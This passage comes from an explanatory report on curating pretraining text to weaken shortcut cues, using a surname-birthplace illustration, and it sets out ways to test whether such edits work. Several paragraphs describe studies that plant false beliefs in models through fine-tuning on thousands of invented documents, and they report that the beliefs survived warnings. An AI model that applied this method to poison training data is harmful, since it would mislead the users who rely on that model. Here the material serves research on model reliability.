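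Other studies have found that paraphrases make factual learning worse. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* traces the disagreement to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update. An earlier study that found gains used batches of 96, and one that found losses used 2,048. A large batch contains more unrelated text, which dilutes what the model learns from the paraphrases. Since large pretraining runs tend to use large batches, gains from small experiments may not carry over to them.

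Rewording a text does not remove a cue that every version keeps. In the surname experiment, each person had 50 differently worded descriptions, all of which paired the surname with the same birthplace.

Varied text also helps a model learn falsehoods. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. If the claim was plausible, the model usually relied on it in related tasks and stuck to it when told to question its beliefs. Varied documents taught the claim better than paraphrases of a single account. A curator should therefore check the claims in a corpus before having a model rewrite it, or the rewriting will spread the errors too.

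### Labelling documents by source

Labeling each document with its source leaves the text unchanged. It could weaken the link between style and reliability that Joshi and colleagues describe, because the model would no longer have to infer the source from the style. Labels can't weaken the surname cue, which is just as strong in reliable sources.

Gao and colleagues put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training, but did not train the model to predict the address. The last 10% of training used plain text, because models trained only on documents with addresses did badly without them. With 160 billion tokens, the 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%.

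Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Users can then choose a group by putting its address in the prompt. When Gao and colleagues put a trivia site's address before commonsense questions, the model got 60.9% right, compared with 53.6% when they used the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested labels on a similar model trained on 100 billion tokens. Full web addresses raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt included five worked examples, but only to 46.9% when it included none. Labels giving each document's quality score didn't help. They could not reproduce the gains from Gao and colleagues' two-stage method, perhaps because they used different data and testing software. They did not use TruthfulQA, so the evidence of improvement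 on that test comes from a single run.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study using artificial grammars, found that training with metadata labels made models worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt. This may explain why the method depends on long prompts, since a model that always sees a label during training has less need to learn to identify the text without one. The method helps least with the short, unlabeled questions that most people ask.

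### Adding cases that break a cue

A curator who knows the cue can add text in which it points to the wrong answer. For a familiar myth, the curator can add text that quotes the myth and corrects it. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four families of open models on data in which 5–10% of the examples paired a falsehood with its correction. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 12 points. The study tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and somebody had to identify each falsehood beforehand.

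For surnames, the difficulty is the amount of text required. In the earlier hypothetical example of 10,000 people, 100 possible birthplaces and a link of strength ρ = 0.9, about 9,010 people match the surname rule and 990 do not.

To make surnames uninformative, the curator must delete people until each surname's usual birthplace is no more common among its bearers than any other. The 990 exceptions are spread over the 99 other birthplaces, about 10 for each, so the curator can keep only about 10 of the 9,010 people who match. That leaves 1,000 of the 10,000 people. In general, deletion leaves a share of 1 − ρ, so removing a stronger cue means deleting more people.

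The table compares this with adding people and with repeating the text about the exceptions. The middle column shows what is needed for a weaker goal, in which half the cases match the rule.

| Edit | Half the cases match | Surnames uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Delete people who match | 8,020 lost | 9,000 lost |
| Add people who don't match | 8,020 added | 891,000 added |
| Repeat the text about each exception | About 9 times | About 900 times |

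Adding people to the pretraining text removes no information from it, but there may not be enough suitable real people. Only a limited number of people called Rossi were born outside Italy, and fewer still have biographies. Invented people could fill the gap, but the model would use up memory on facts about people who don't exist.

Repeating each exception nine times, preferably in different words, looks practical, but the model could memorise the 990 exceptions and still infer everyone else's birthplace from their surname. Its answers about the Argentine-born chemist's birthplace would improve, but it would be no more careful about unfamiliar people.

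A curator could also rewrite the text to give all 10,000 people random surnames. This would break the link between surname and birthplace while keeping every biography. The model would then learn birthplaces under the wrong names, so the method suits an experiment better than a product. Rewording the biographies without changing the names would leave the ratio at 9,010 to 990.

### When the cue is a true regularity

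Even if these edits took no effort, a developer might not want to make surnames uninformative. The link between Rossi and Italy is real, and it helps a model guess how to pronounce a name, follow a family history or say where a stranger's ancestors probably came from. A model trained on the balanced text would do worse at all of these tasks.

The regularity also saves memory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) separates what a model can learn about the world into transferable rules and single facts. In the illustration, a model that has learned the surname rule needs about 1.1 bits per person on average to store a birthplace, because most people fit the rule. A model that hasn't learned it needs 6.6 bits. Removing the link between surname and birthplace while keeping all 10,000 people would mean that their birthplaces took about six times as much memory, so a model already at its limit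 would lose some of those birthplaces or other facts.

A better aim may be to keep the association but stop the model from stating a guess as fact. Curators could help by adding text that gives a cue but marks the fact it suggests as unknown, such as "Her surname is Italian, but no record gives her birthplace." Sentences like this are probably scarce in ordinary text, because people usually leave out what they don't know. A model trained on enough such sentences might learn to hedge about unfamiliar people.

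The model might also hedge about people whose birthplaces appear in the training text, if it relied on their surnames instead of memorising the facts. Its answers would be honest but less informative than that text. To state those birthplaces plainly and still hedge about people who aren't in the text, the model would have to memorise birthplaces even for people who fit the surname rule.

### Acting before the association forms

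Curation still has an advantage over every other remedy because it acts before the model learns the association. Detectors look for errors after the model has learned the cue, and they do worst when the cue is strong. Refusal training also came too late in the surname experiment. Extra thinking and supplied facts can correct many answers, but the developer has to provide them every time, and the model keeps the association. Curation happens once and benefits every assistant built on the pretrained model.

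Correcting a model after training can be hard. When Slocum and colleagues told their model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, its belief in the planted claims fell only slightly. Detailed contrary evidence reduced that belief much more. Their experiment tested false claims, not shortcut cues, but it suggests that a general warning won't undo what a model has learned from many documents.

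The argument for removing cues early is strongest for those with little use, such as text copied across hundreds of sites and sentence forms tied to one subject. It is weakest for surnames, because removing those cues early also removes a useful rule.

### Judging whether an edit worked

A developer who edits the training text to reduce a shortcut could judge the result as follows.

1. Name the cue before editing, along with the errors it should cause and the improvement that would count as success. Otherwise, among hundreds of test scores, some will improve by chance.

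2. Hold out questions on which the cue gives the wrong answer, such as the birthplaces of people called Rossi who were born outside Italy. The training text should contain the facts but not the questions. Each model should also answer simple questions about those facts, so that missing knowledge doesn't pass for a shortcut.

3. Train an unedited model of the same size on the same number of tokens, and another on text with an equally large random edit. In the illustration, deleting 9,000 people at random leaves 1,000, of whom about 901 still match the surname rule. If that model improves as much as the edited one, the cue was not the reason. Each version needs several runs. *LMEnt*, the Wikipedia corpus indexed by person and thing, makes such comparisons cheaper. Its models trained on at most 4.7% of the usual amount of text for their size but answered 66% of questions about popular subjects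 correctly, close to the 67% of an established model, Pythia-1.4B.

4. Test what the model does with the fact as well as whether it can state it. Tian and Rizoiu compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching true ones, using a card game that depended on knowing capital cities. The false training changed nearly all the direct answers but raised false choices in the game by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points. In other cases the model answered the direct question correctly and the false text still affected its choices. A developer should therefore request whole biographies as well as asking where each person was born.

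5. Choose a score that rises only when the model improves. Researchers often check whether a model prefers the right answer to one particular wrong answer. When Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to two, accuracy on this test rose from 47% to 79%, but the share of probability on the correct solutions stayed at 48%. The model had only divided its errors among more alternatives. Similarly, an edit might make a model switch from always answering "Rome" to choosing among Rome, Milan and Naples without making "Argentina" any more likely.

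6. Look for new cues. With the surname link gone, the model may rely more on first names or universities. Added documents may share a source or a style that predicts their answers, especially if one model wrote them all.

7. Count the facts that the edited model has lost, and report the rare ones separately. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) compared models trained on the same text and found that most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed on rare ones. An average over well-known people could therefore look unchanged even if the edit had erased most of the obscure ones.
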